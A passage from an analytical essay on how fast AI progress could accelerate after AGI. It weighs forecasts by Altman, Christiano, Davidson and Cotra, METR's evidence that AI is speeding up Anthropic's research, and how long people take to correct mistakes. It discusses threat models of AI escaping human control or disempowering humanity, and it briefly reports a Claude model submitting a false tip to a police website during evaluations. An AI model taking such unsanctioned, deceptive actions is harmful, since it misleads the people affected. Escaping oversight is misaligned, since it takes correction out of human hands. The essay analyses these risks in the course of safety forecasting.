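But a chip in use can be reassigned. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its chips for research and the rest to serve customers. If it develops an AI that can do research by itself, it can move every chip to research and have ten times the research capacity within days, though it would give up its revenue. The build-out has therefore weakened Altman's argument considerably, even if none of the chips is idle.

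### Altman's revision

Three years after he described the quadrant, Altman predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He was speaking at Express Adda, a public conversation in New Delhi that Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) dates to February 2026. He called AGI "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off". His reason was that the AI OpenAI already used internally was speeding up the company's research.

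By the end of the year, Altman was proposing limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. In a statement of 30 November, reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), he said the limits would rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that a week later, on the podcast of Andreessen's firm a16z, he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but said he cared more about people staying in control. He was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help, without something going wrong.

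Altman also said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, but that he cannot now make a confident judgement about 2029, according to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the podcast.

He still wants a slow takeoff. In 2023 he hoped that an early start would help bring one about. In 2026, with AGI apparently close, he thinks people will have to impose one. That is a large concession from someone who shares the accelerationists' instincts, though he heads a company that sells AI and has commercial reasons to describe it as powerful.

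### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, saw a tension between short timelines and slow takeoff years earlier. He described it in a comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Under Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. If takeoff were slow and AGI came in 2030, he reasoned, output should double during 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. The economy should therefore probably have been accelerating when he wrote, but he saw no sign of it.

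The required growth has since increased. If output grows by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 35% in 2027 and 40% in 2028 to complete the four-year doubling by the end of 2028.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that Christiano's view assumes investors promptly find and exploit profitable opportunities. If a moderate increase in computing power would produce something enormously valuable and nobody has paid for it, then investors have missed a very large opportunity, which means they can also be taken by surprise.

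People who accept that imminent AGI and slow takeoff are in tension can give up either belief. Kokotajlo wrote that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, mostly concluded that AGI was unlikely within ten years, while he himself mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. He recalled Christiano saying that fast takeoff was probable if AGI did come within ten years, and invited Christiano to correct him if he had this wrong.

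Christiano, the best-known advocate of slow takeoff, now has a very short timeline. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano saw a one in three chance that within a year there would be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, unless developers slowed down. World output has not come close to doubling over the past four years. If such a superintelligence did arrive within the year, takeoff would be closer to Yudkowsky's version, in which it happens without warning signs in economic statistics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can, and wants them to pause work on better algorithms until their security and safety methods are ready.

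Kokotajlo's objection depends on AGI and explosive growth arriving at about the same time, which an accelerationist can dispute. If businesses take ten years to put AGI to work, AGI could arrive in 2028 and output could still pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff in the late 2030s. But Kokotajlo thinks output is a poor metric to watch, and expects people to lose control of events before output accelerates.

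If growth comes only after AGI, however, accelerationists lose the early economic warning that made Christiano's slow takeoff reassuring.

### What Davidson's model adds

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy quantified the connection. His model starts from the amount of computation needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, while cheaper chips and higher spending increase the amount developers can afford. AGI becomes possible once developers can afford the amount needed.

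The model also includes feedback. As AI takes over tasks in chip design and research on algorithms, both advance faster, which brings the next tasks within reach. Davidson estimated that by the time AI could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

Takeoff again means the period from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means a business could profitably hand the task to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

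Davidson's central guess was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ FLOP. He also gave rough probabilities for a requirement of about 10³¹, which is 100,000 times smaller and would bring AGI much closer.

| Takeoff shorter than | If AGI needs 10³⁶ FLOP | If AGI needs 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One year | about 25% | about 40% |
| Three years | about 50% | about 70% |
| Ten years | about 80% | about 90% |

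The less compute AGI requires, the shorter the takeoff, because developers need to add less compute to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Suppose developers can already train AI with the equivalent of 10²⁸ FLOP, and it still cannot do 20% of the tasks. If AGI needs 10³¹ FLOP, going from 20% to 100% must take less than a 1,000-fold increase. If AGI needs 10³⁶, it could take up to a 100-million-fold increase. Davidson's best guess was 10,000-fold. He expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff and perhaps a hundredfold. At those rates, takeoff would last between two and six years.

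Nobody knows how much more computation it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of human cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Davidson argues from biology that the gap may be small. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees probably could not do 20% of our cognitive work however well they were trained. If tripling the size of an AI model makes a similar difference, closing the gap would require only about ten times as much computation.

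He argues that the capability takeoff may be long because machines are much better at some tasks than others. We may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, mostly by methods that brought us no closer to automating the rest. AI could likewise take over a fifth of today's work through speed and memory, then struggle with the remainder. I think this is the accelerationist's best argument for a long capability takeoff, but it is also a reason to expect AGI later.

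Davidson also found a relationship that runs the other way. If the difficulty of AGI stays the same, a takeoff two years shorter goes with AGI arriving three years later. In a long takeoff, useful AI appears early and helps with the research, so AGI comes sooner. AGI could therefore seem close either because it is easier than expected, which suggests a fast takeoff, or because partial automation has been helping for some time, which suggests a slower one.

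The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Kokotajlo entered his own: AGI needing 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only a hundredfold gap in compute between 20% and 100% automation, and larger returns from research on algorithms. The model then projected AI doing 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with a singularity in mid-2028. Davidson warned that his probabilities were still in flux and could easily change with further evidence. His model leaves out shortages of training data and assumes that workers move instantly from automated tasks to the remaining ones. He thought the second simplification mattered more for the wider economy than for AI research.

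In 2023 he also thought AGI was unlikely by 2030 and probably wouldn't arrive by 2035. Anyone who now expects it by 2030 rejects his central guess, so the right-hand column of the table is more relevant to them than the middle one.

Davidson's estimate for the step from AGI to superintelligence matters more to an accelerationist. He guessed that it would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower, because developers could immediately put a vast number of AI workers on the problem. His later work has concentrated on that step. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, better software alone will produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it will produce more than ten years of progress in that time. So he still expects a rapid step but considers its most extreme forms unlikely.

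### Short timelines to what?

Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at the AI evaluator METR, thinks the argument about extinction has always been about timelines. In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, she notes that even people who doubt the danger now expect AGI within ten years, or five, or think it arrived two months ago. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to change the physical world.

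To make the disagreement explicit, she proposes measuring progress against the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technologies over the last 20 years. If AI could do all of their intellectual work in 2028, how many years of progress at the old pace would each calendar year bring?

On the classic fast view, the answer stays close to one for some months while AI improves itself inside data centres. It then rises sharply, and technologies that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI can't keep accelerating until machines have also taken over the physical side of making AI, such as building chips. People would see the change coming, but the world would still go from automated science to unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most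 sceptics expect what she calls no takeoff at all, meaning that AI brings only a modest increase or is needed just to keep up the old pace.

The yardstick helps explain why people who agree about AGI disagree about policy. If progress ran at 400 years per calendar year, a six-month lead in AI would be worth two centuries of weapons technology. At 1.2 years per calendar year, the same lead would be worth about seven months. Someone who expects the faster rate will worry about one country or company overpowering all the others, a worry that will make little sense to someone who expects the slower one.

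In October 2025 Cotra told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the slower camp relies on the economic record of the last 100 to 150 years. Growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year as electricity, washing machines, television and computers arrived. On this view, new technology keeps growth from falling, and AI will be the next technology to do so. The slower camp also thinks that projects nearly always take longer than planned, for reasons that people's simple accounts leave out.

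The faster camp points to older history, when growth was much slower than today's 2%, perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC. In their account, more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, that loop could start again without the wait for children to grow up. The slower camp thinks the ancient data are too poor to rely on, but both camps accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well under 1%.

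Even Cotra's "slow" view is not very reassuring for an accelerationist, because she thinks uncontrollably powerful superintelligence might arrive a year or less after AI research is automated. She also says that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably expect it to start later, the same connection that Kokotajlo and Davidson found.

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from weak definitions of AGI. According to Cotra, people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean something milder by the term, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

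In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists some of the other events people have in mind when they give a date, including AI taking over AI research, AI having some physical effect, and the point after which human decisions no longer make a difference. The AI Futures Project separates an AI that can take over AI research from one that could automate all white-collar work, and Mowshowitz expects the second to follow the first quickly. People who define AGI as either of these should therefore give similar dates, while someone who has a supervised office assistant in mind may give a date years earlier.

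Patel combines a strong definition of AGI with a short timeline. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. Yet he has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, and he thinks it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Because he thinks AGI isn't here yet, he can't treat the limited effect of today's models as evidence that takeoff from AGI will be slow. Someone who has already declared that AGI is here can easily make that mistake.

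### What holds impact back

The most plausible version of "AGI soon, slow takeoff" is that AI's impact will grow slowly even if its capabilities grow fast. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in only about three years. But he thought that, if people keep AI under control, businesses would take around ten years to go from using it for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

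Computers and the internet took decades to have a noticeable effect on growth. Workers and firms that AI threatens to replace will try to block it, and many people will be reluctant to hand important decisions to machines even when there is evidence that the machines are safe. Regulators can delay a product for years. AGI would also have to wait for the results of physical experiments. For example, a battery has to go through its charging cycles before anyone knows how long it lasts.

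Altman makes a similar distinction, at least about jobs. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* quotes him telling The Indian Express that change "won't be as fast as some people in society predict". At the 2026 India AI summit, according to The Core, he said that more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. These claims are consistent if AI changes workplaces more slowly than it advances in laboratories.

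Economic output may also be a poor measure of AI's impact. AI has made pictures and video so cheap that producing vastly more of them adds little to measured output. According to 凤凰网, Altman said on the a16z podcast that output might even fall while people's lives got much better. So someone relying on growth figures might not recognize a takeoff until most of it had happened.

These delays are weakest inside the AI companies. Their staff understand the technology, and the companies need no regulator's permission to use it on their own code and profit immediately if it works. A company might even prefer to spend its computing power on building better AI instead of selling the AI it already has, and then release something far more capable all at once. People still slow the work down, though a company has a strong incentive to remove that delay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's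 staff set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed human help.

Davidson's figure of ten years also depends on AI remaining under human control. Delays in adoption limit AI's impact because people decide where to use it. He thought that if AI systems could act against those decisions, their impact might rise very suddenly, and faster than their capabilities. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year, around 3% of output, to the world economy.

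### How much does nearness raise the odds of speed?

By Davidson's estimates, a slow takeoff is moderately less likely if AGI is easier to reach. When he lowers the requirement for AGI by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff longer than three years falls from 50% to 30%, and the chance of one longer than ten years falls from 20% to 10%. It is therefore unlikely, but not absurd, that AGI will arrive soon and be followed by a capability takeoff of several years, as some accelerationists expect. An accelerationist who expects the takeoff to last decades needs a specific reason to think the later steps will be much harder than the earlier ones.

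Informed people still disagree about both dates. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needs a plan in either case.

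How much the nearness of AGI should affect someone's view of takeoff also depends on why they think it is near. If they have only adopted a weaker definition of AGI, they have learned nothing about takeoff. If they think enormous spending on chips has brought AGI closer, the overhang argument gives them some reason to expect a slower takeoff, though less than it did in 2023. But in 2026 Altman called AGI close because AI was speeding up AI research. The same process would make takeoff fast, so an accelerationist who shares his reason but expects a slow takeoff has to explain why the process would stop or slow down soon after AGI arrives.

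## Is exponential progress slow enough to correct?

Verdon would say that self-reinforcing progress is "one big exponential" and never runs away to infinity. But exponential growth can mean doubling every ten years or every ten days, so people could still have too little time to fix what goes wrong.

### Two kinds of curve

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so something that doubles every 12 months grows 32-fold every five years. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, and at that point the formula gives infinity.

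Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart early on. Both of these examples double in the first year. After 18 months, the exponential has reached 2.8 times its starting level and the hyperbola four times. After 23 months, the exponential has reached just under four times and the hyperbola 24 times.

### When AI does the research

A simple model shows which curve AI research might follow. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, while the supply of chips stays fixed. Let R be all the research done so far, and let A be the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of each chip. Then

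A = R^r

where r is the number of times software doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. AI supplies research at a rate proportional to A, so software that is twice as good gets through twice as much research in a month.

If r is 1, the first doubling of software requires R to go from 1 to 2, which takes one unit of research. The second requires R to go from 2 to 4, which takes two units. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes as long as the first, and growth is exponential.

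If r is 0.7, good ideas become scarce more quickly. Each doubling of software takes about 2.7 times as much research as the last, while the AI works only twice as fast, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long. If r is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, and the time needed falls by about 30%. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the one before. Growth is therefore hyperbolic whenever r is greater than 1.

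The table shows how many months each of the first five doublings would take if the first took 12. Together they make software 32 times better.

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 118.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 48.3 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 33.7 |

A plain exponential that doubles every three months reaches the same point in 15 months, sooner than any of these. It also stays ahead of the r = 1.2 hyperbola until about month 108, when both would have grown about 70 billion-fold. Something would presumably have stopped both long before then.

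Progress with diminishing returns can reach a given level sooner than an explosion if it starts fast enough. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes three months, software becomes 32 times better in about 30 months, four months sooner than if r is 2 and the first doubling takes a year. So even a proof that AI progress will be exponential, or that it will gradually slow down, would not show that people have time to react. Verdon would also need to give a doubling time.

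Physical limits don't ensure that progress is slow enough to correct. In the r = 2 case, the formula reaches infinity at month 41. If physics prevents software from ever becoming more than 1,024 times better than it was at the start, the curve stops shortly before month 40, but the last five doublings still take only six months in total.

### How large is r?

In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put r somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a 32-fold improvement takes 98 years when r is 0.4 and 28 months when r is 3.6. If the probability is spread evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 58% chance that r is above 1 and growth is hyperbolic.

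They also thought that fully automating AI research would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a central estimate of 8. If software had been doubling every 12 months, an eightfold speed-up would cut the next doubling to six weeks. From that starting rate, the 32-fold improvement would take about six months if r is 1.2 and about 15 months if r is 0.7.

The 60% and 20% probabilities in the previous section came from Davidson and Houlden's simulations. They are lower than the simple model might suggest, partly because returns in the simulations fall as software approaches its limits. The inputs depend heavily on judgement, since nobody has yet seen AI do all of AI research.

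In a July research note, METR (2026) described a similar model that two of its researchers had built with seven other economists. They avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in different ways. Some apply it to any feedback from better AI models to further improvement, which happens in the simple model whenever r is above zero. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which requires r above 1, or for research that needs no people.

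The two researchers listed several things that could stall an acceleration, including shortages of data, computing power or experiments. They didn't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as models improve.

### Is it still one exponential?

Since Verdon gave his forecast in 2023, evaluators have measured whether progress is speeding up. One of their tools, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmark results into a single score. When progress is steady, the score rises by about the same number of points each year. If each point represents the same percentage gain in effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute at a constant rate appears on the index as a straight line.

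The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

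The main evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4.

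When the line becomes 1.9 times as steep, the doubling time has fallen by nearly half, so progress does not fit a single exponential. It may be hyperbolic, or it may have switched from one exponential to a faster one, and a year of data is too little to tell which.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. In Grace's terms, that would be a discontinuity without an acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

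A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's assessment by comparing individual companies. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Progress at the leading edge of the field has not become four times as fast, as it would have if the two speed-ups had compounded. On this reading, each company got a one-time gain from training models to reason, and Anthropic got it later.

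Epoch AI, which maintains the original index, found that progress accelerated on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived, but it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. The acceleration may therefore be concentrated in the kinds of work that companies have trained their models to do.

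METR, by contrast, tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because, METR says, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster.

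### How much work AI would have to be doing

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If half of past progress came from more training compute and half from better algorithms, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. She uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

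Researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If labour and experimental compute are equally important, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. The easiest ideas run out sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra roughly guesses that AI now has to make researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

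This arithmetic gives accelerationists some support. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would drift back towards its old rate, because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Even steady exponential progress at the new pace requires AI to speed up researchers more and more. But if AI continues to improve, it may do this. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

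In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for the feedback loop with computing power held fixed. He divides the loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour increases the total research effort, and the effort makes AI more capable. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. He raised his estimates of the other two only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back later.

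He concludes that accelerating progress has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". He also notes that progress would become much faster after full automation even if it did not keep accelerating, as in the r = 0.7 case above.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical. He argues that much of the recent improvement comes from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that benchmarks test the same kind of task. He also points to an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents managed the engineering but didn't respond well to feedback or recognise when an approach had failed.

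Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. If so, doubling the number of copies would produce less than twice as much useful research, and the simple model would overstate how fast software improves. This is a reasonable objection to extrapolating from benchmarks to full automation, but a weaker one to METR's finding about the present, since Anthropic can progress faster while people still choose the ideas. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change.

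### OpenAI's loss and Google's index

OpenAI's data appear to show a much larger acceleration, but in a narrower quantity. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested how well each model predicted code from the company's codebase that was kept out of the training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

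The test uses base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants and agents, so the result does not mean that OpenAI's products are improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes, including the ECI, do not show the break. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, which would affect their task performance but not this measure.

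OpenAI may also have been catching up. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then moved quickly to larger training runs.

This explanation works only if the old rate was unusually low. Nine months at the new rate reduce log-perplexity by about 0.117, as much as five years at the old rate. Two years of delayed progress at the old rate would account for only 0.044 of that. But if pretraining had stalled, the old rate would understate what ordinary research could achieve, so gw may be right.

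Even if he is, a burst of catching up still gives everyone else less time. Someone who needs a year to respond to a more capable model is in the same position whether the model came from self-improving AI or from two years of research that produced results all at once.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

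By the end of November, DeepMind's message had changed. Al Bayan, which publishes Financial Times articles in Arabic, ran an interview with the lab's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, under a headline saying that the lab's models develop themselves. The News International reported that he had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This need not contradict the October report, because AI can contribute to each gain without making the gains come faster.

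The three findings could all be correct, because they cover different things. METR measured how Anthropic's models score on well-specified benchmark tasks, OpenAI measured how well its base models predict code, and DeepMind tracked its own models on its own index. Together, the findings suggest that "one big exponential" still describes DeepMind's progress but no longer describes Anthropic's. OpenAI's loss data don't settle whether it describes OpenAI's. The findings do not show that the field as a whole is progressing hyperbolically.

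### How far AI moves before anyone responds

Whether people can correct a mistake depends on how far AI advances while they are responding. Let L be the correction lag, the time needed to notice a harmful development, agree on a response and put it into effect. If capability doubles every D months, then during the lag it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If a correction takes 24 months and AI capability doubles every 12, capability grows fourfold in the meantime. If capability doubles every four months, a rule written for one generation of AI takes effect when the current systems are 64 times as capable. To keep the growth to fourfold, people would have to finish the whole process in eight months.

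Acceleration shortens D, so the same lag becomes more dangerous. In the mild r = 1.2 hyperbola from the table, software improves about 4.4-fold in the first 24 months and about 19-fold in the 24 months after the fifth doubling. A government that had coped with the first period might reasonably but wrongly expect to cope with the second.

The same reasoning applies to METR's estimates if points on the index represent equal percentage gains. If a response used to arrive after capability had grown fourfold, it would arrive after about 14-fold growth at 1.9 times the old rate, and after about sevenfold growth at 1.4 times, the figure for all developers together.

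Governments can be very slow. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply two years later. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment has postponed them to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The first of these duties will therefore apply 40 months after the law came into force, 16 months later than planned.

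These duties mostly concern safety and discrimination in ordinary products, and governments may act faster in an emergency. But the duties show how long a large legal system can take to act even after lawmakers have agreed on what to do.

Companies can react sooner. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, that detecting and reporting the incident had taken two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable". On 9 October, about three months after the tip, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tip went to spam and did little harm.

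| Lag | Growth if capability doubles every 12 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months: detecting and reporting the false tip | 1.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 16 months: the EU's postponement | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 24 months: the example above | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 40 months: from the AI Act's entry into force to its first high-risk duties | 10-fold | about 1,000-fold |

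Noticing an acceleration takes time too. Anthropic has a safety threshold that is met when AI has doubled the speed of progress, or when the company expects it to. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. Five days after that, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

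At twice the old rate, those four months brought about as much progress as eight months had before. Evaluators were working inside the company during that time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges in its full title that METR's staff also find recent public models harder to assess.

### Could correction speed up as well?

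An accelerationist can reply that AI will help the people who respond. If AI halves the lag whenever it halves the doubling time, then L/D stays the same and acceleration makes nothing worse. This is quite plausible for some problems. AI can search logs for misbehaviour, find weaknesses in software and write fixes, all faster as it improves.

But AI does not speed up every part of a response equally. Suppose a 24-month lag consists of six months of technical work and 18 months in which people negotiate, hold hearings and adapt their organisations. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast, the lag falls only to 18.6 months. With a four-month doubling time, capability still grows about 25-fold before the response takes effect. To limit that growth to fourfold, people would also have to cut the 18 months of non-technical work to about 7.4.

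Defenders also need access to good AI. Anthropic's assessment included unreleased models more capable than its public ones, and outsiders cannot use those to prepare. A hospital or a water company may be defending itself with last year's model and will need time to install the next one. Some accelerationists want to speed up defensive technology in particular to deal with this problem.

Verdon relies more on markets, which can react well before a legislature does. A customer can cancel a contract the day an AI system fails, and an insurer can raise its prices the following month. Even with a four-month doubling time, growth over a two-month lag is only 1.4-fold. This argument is strong for faults that customers can see and suppliers can repair, and it is probably better than anything Verdon says about exponentials.

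Market correction works less well when no customer is involved. The false police tip came from Anthropic's own use of Claude, where no buyer could notice it. AI that speeds up research inside a company may not reach the market for months. Competition can also restrict the free flow of information that Verdon expects to guide buyers towards safe products. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence from the public because it might help other developers.

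Markets can also shorten the doubling time. If investors learn that AI is speeding up AI research, many will want to put more money into that research. So a market that corrects faulty products within weeks may also speed up the research that makes larger mistakes possible.

The best objection to the formula is that a model 64 times as capable on some index does not do 64 times as much damage. Most of its new abilities may be harmless, and some will be useful for safety. METR thought the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but it still agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. The formula measures how out of date a response will be when it arrives, not how bad the problem will be.

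However, some harms only become possible once AI reaches a certain level of capability. An AI system that cannot quite take over a power grid does no damage of that kind, but a slightly better one might do a great deal. People have to respond after the first warning and before AI reaches that level. If the warning comes when AI has a quarter of the necessary capability, they have two doubling times, which is two years if capability doubles every 12 months but only eight months if it doubles every four.

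## What did accelerationist caricatures of "foom" leave out?

"Foom" is slang for a sudden, local intelligence explosion, in which one AI system improves itself until it outgrows everything else. People who use the word, whether to warn of such an event or to mock the idea, often run together five claims:

- Takeoff is fast, leaving people too little time to respond.
- Takeoff is discontinuous, so that capability jumps well above its earlier trend.
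- Takeoff happens in one project, which leaves all the others behind.
- Takeoff quickly yields physical power, for example through nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule.
- Takeoff has no practical ceiling.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose someone gives each of the five a 60% chance and treats them as independent. They would then give all five together only about an 8% chance, so they could confidently reject foom as a package and still think a fast takeoff more likely than not. The claims are not independent, but an argument against one may still barely weaken the others.

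### Good's last invention

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

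That argument contains much less than foom came to mean. Good said that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind, but he gave no doubling time and did not say that one project would pull ahead or that growth would be unlimited. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes one dated forecast, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the timeline, but that does not show that he was wrong about the takeoff.

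Good, who first described the intelligence explosion, also wanted the machine built soon. He opened the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He saw no need to deny that the result would be explosive. He also recognised the problem of control, since he said the machine would be the last invention we need to make only if it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control.

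### Hanson's objection

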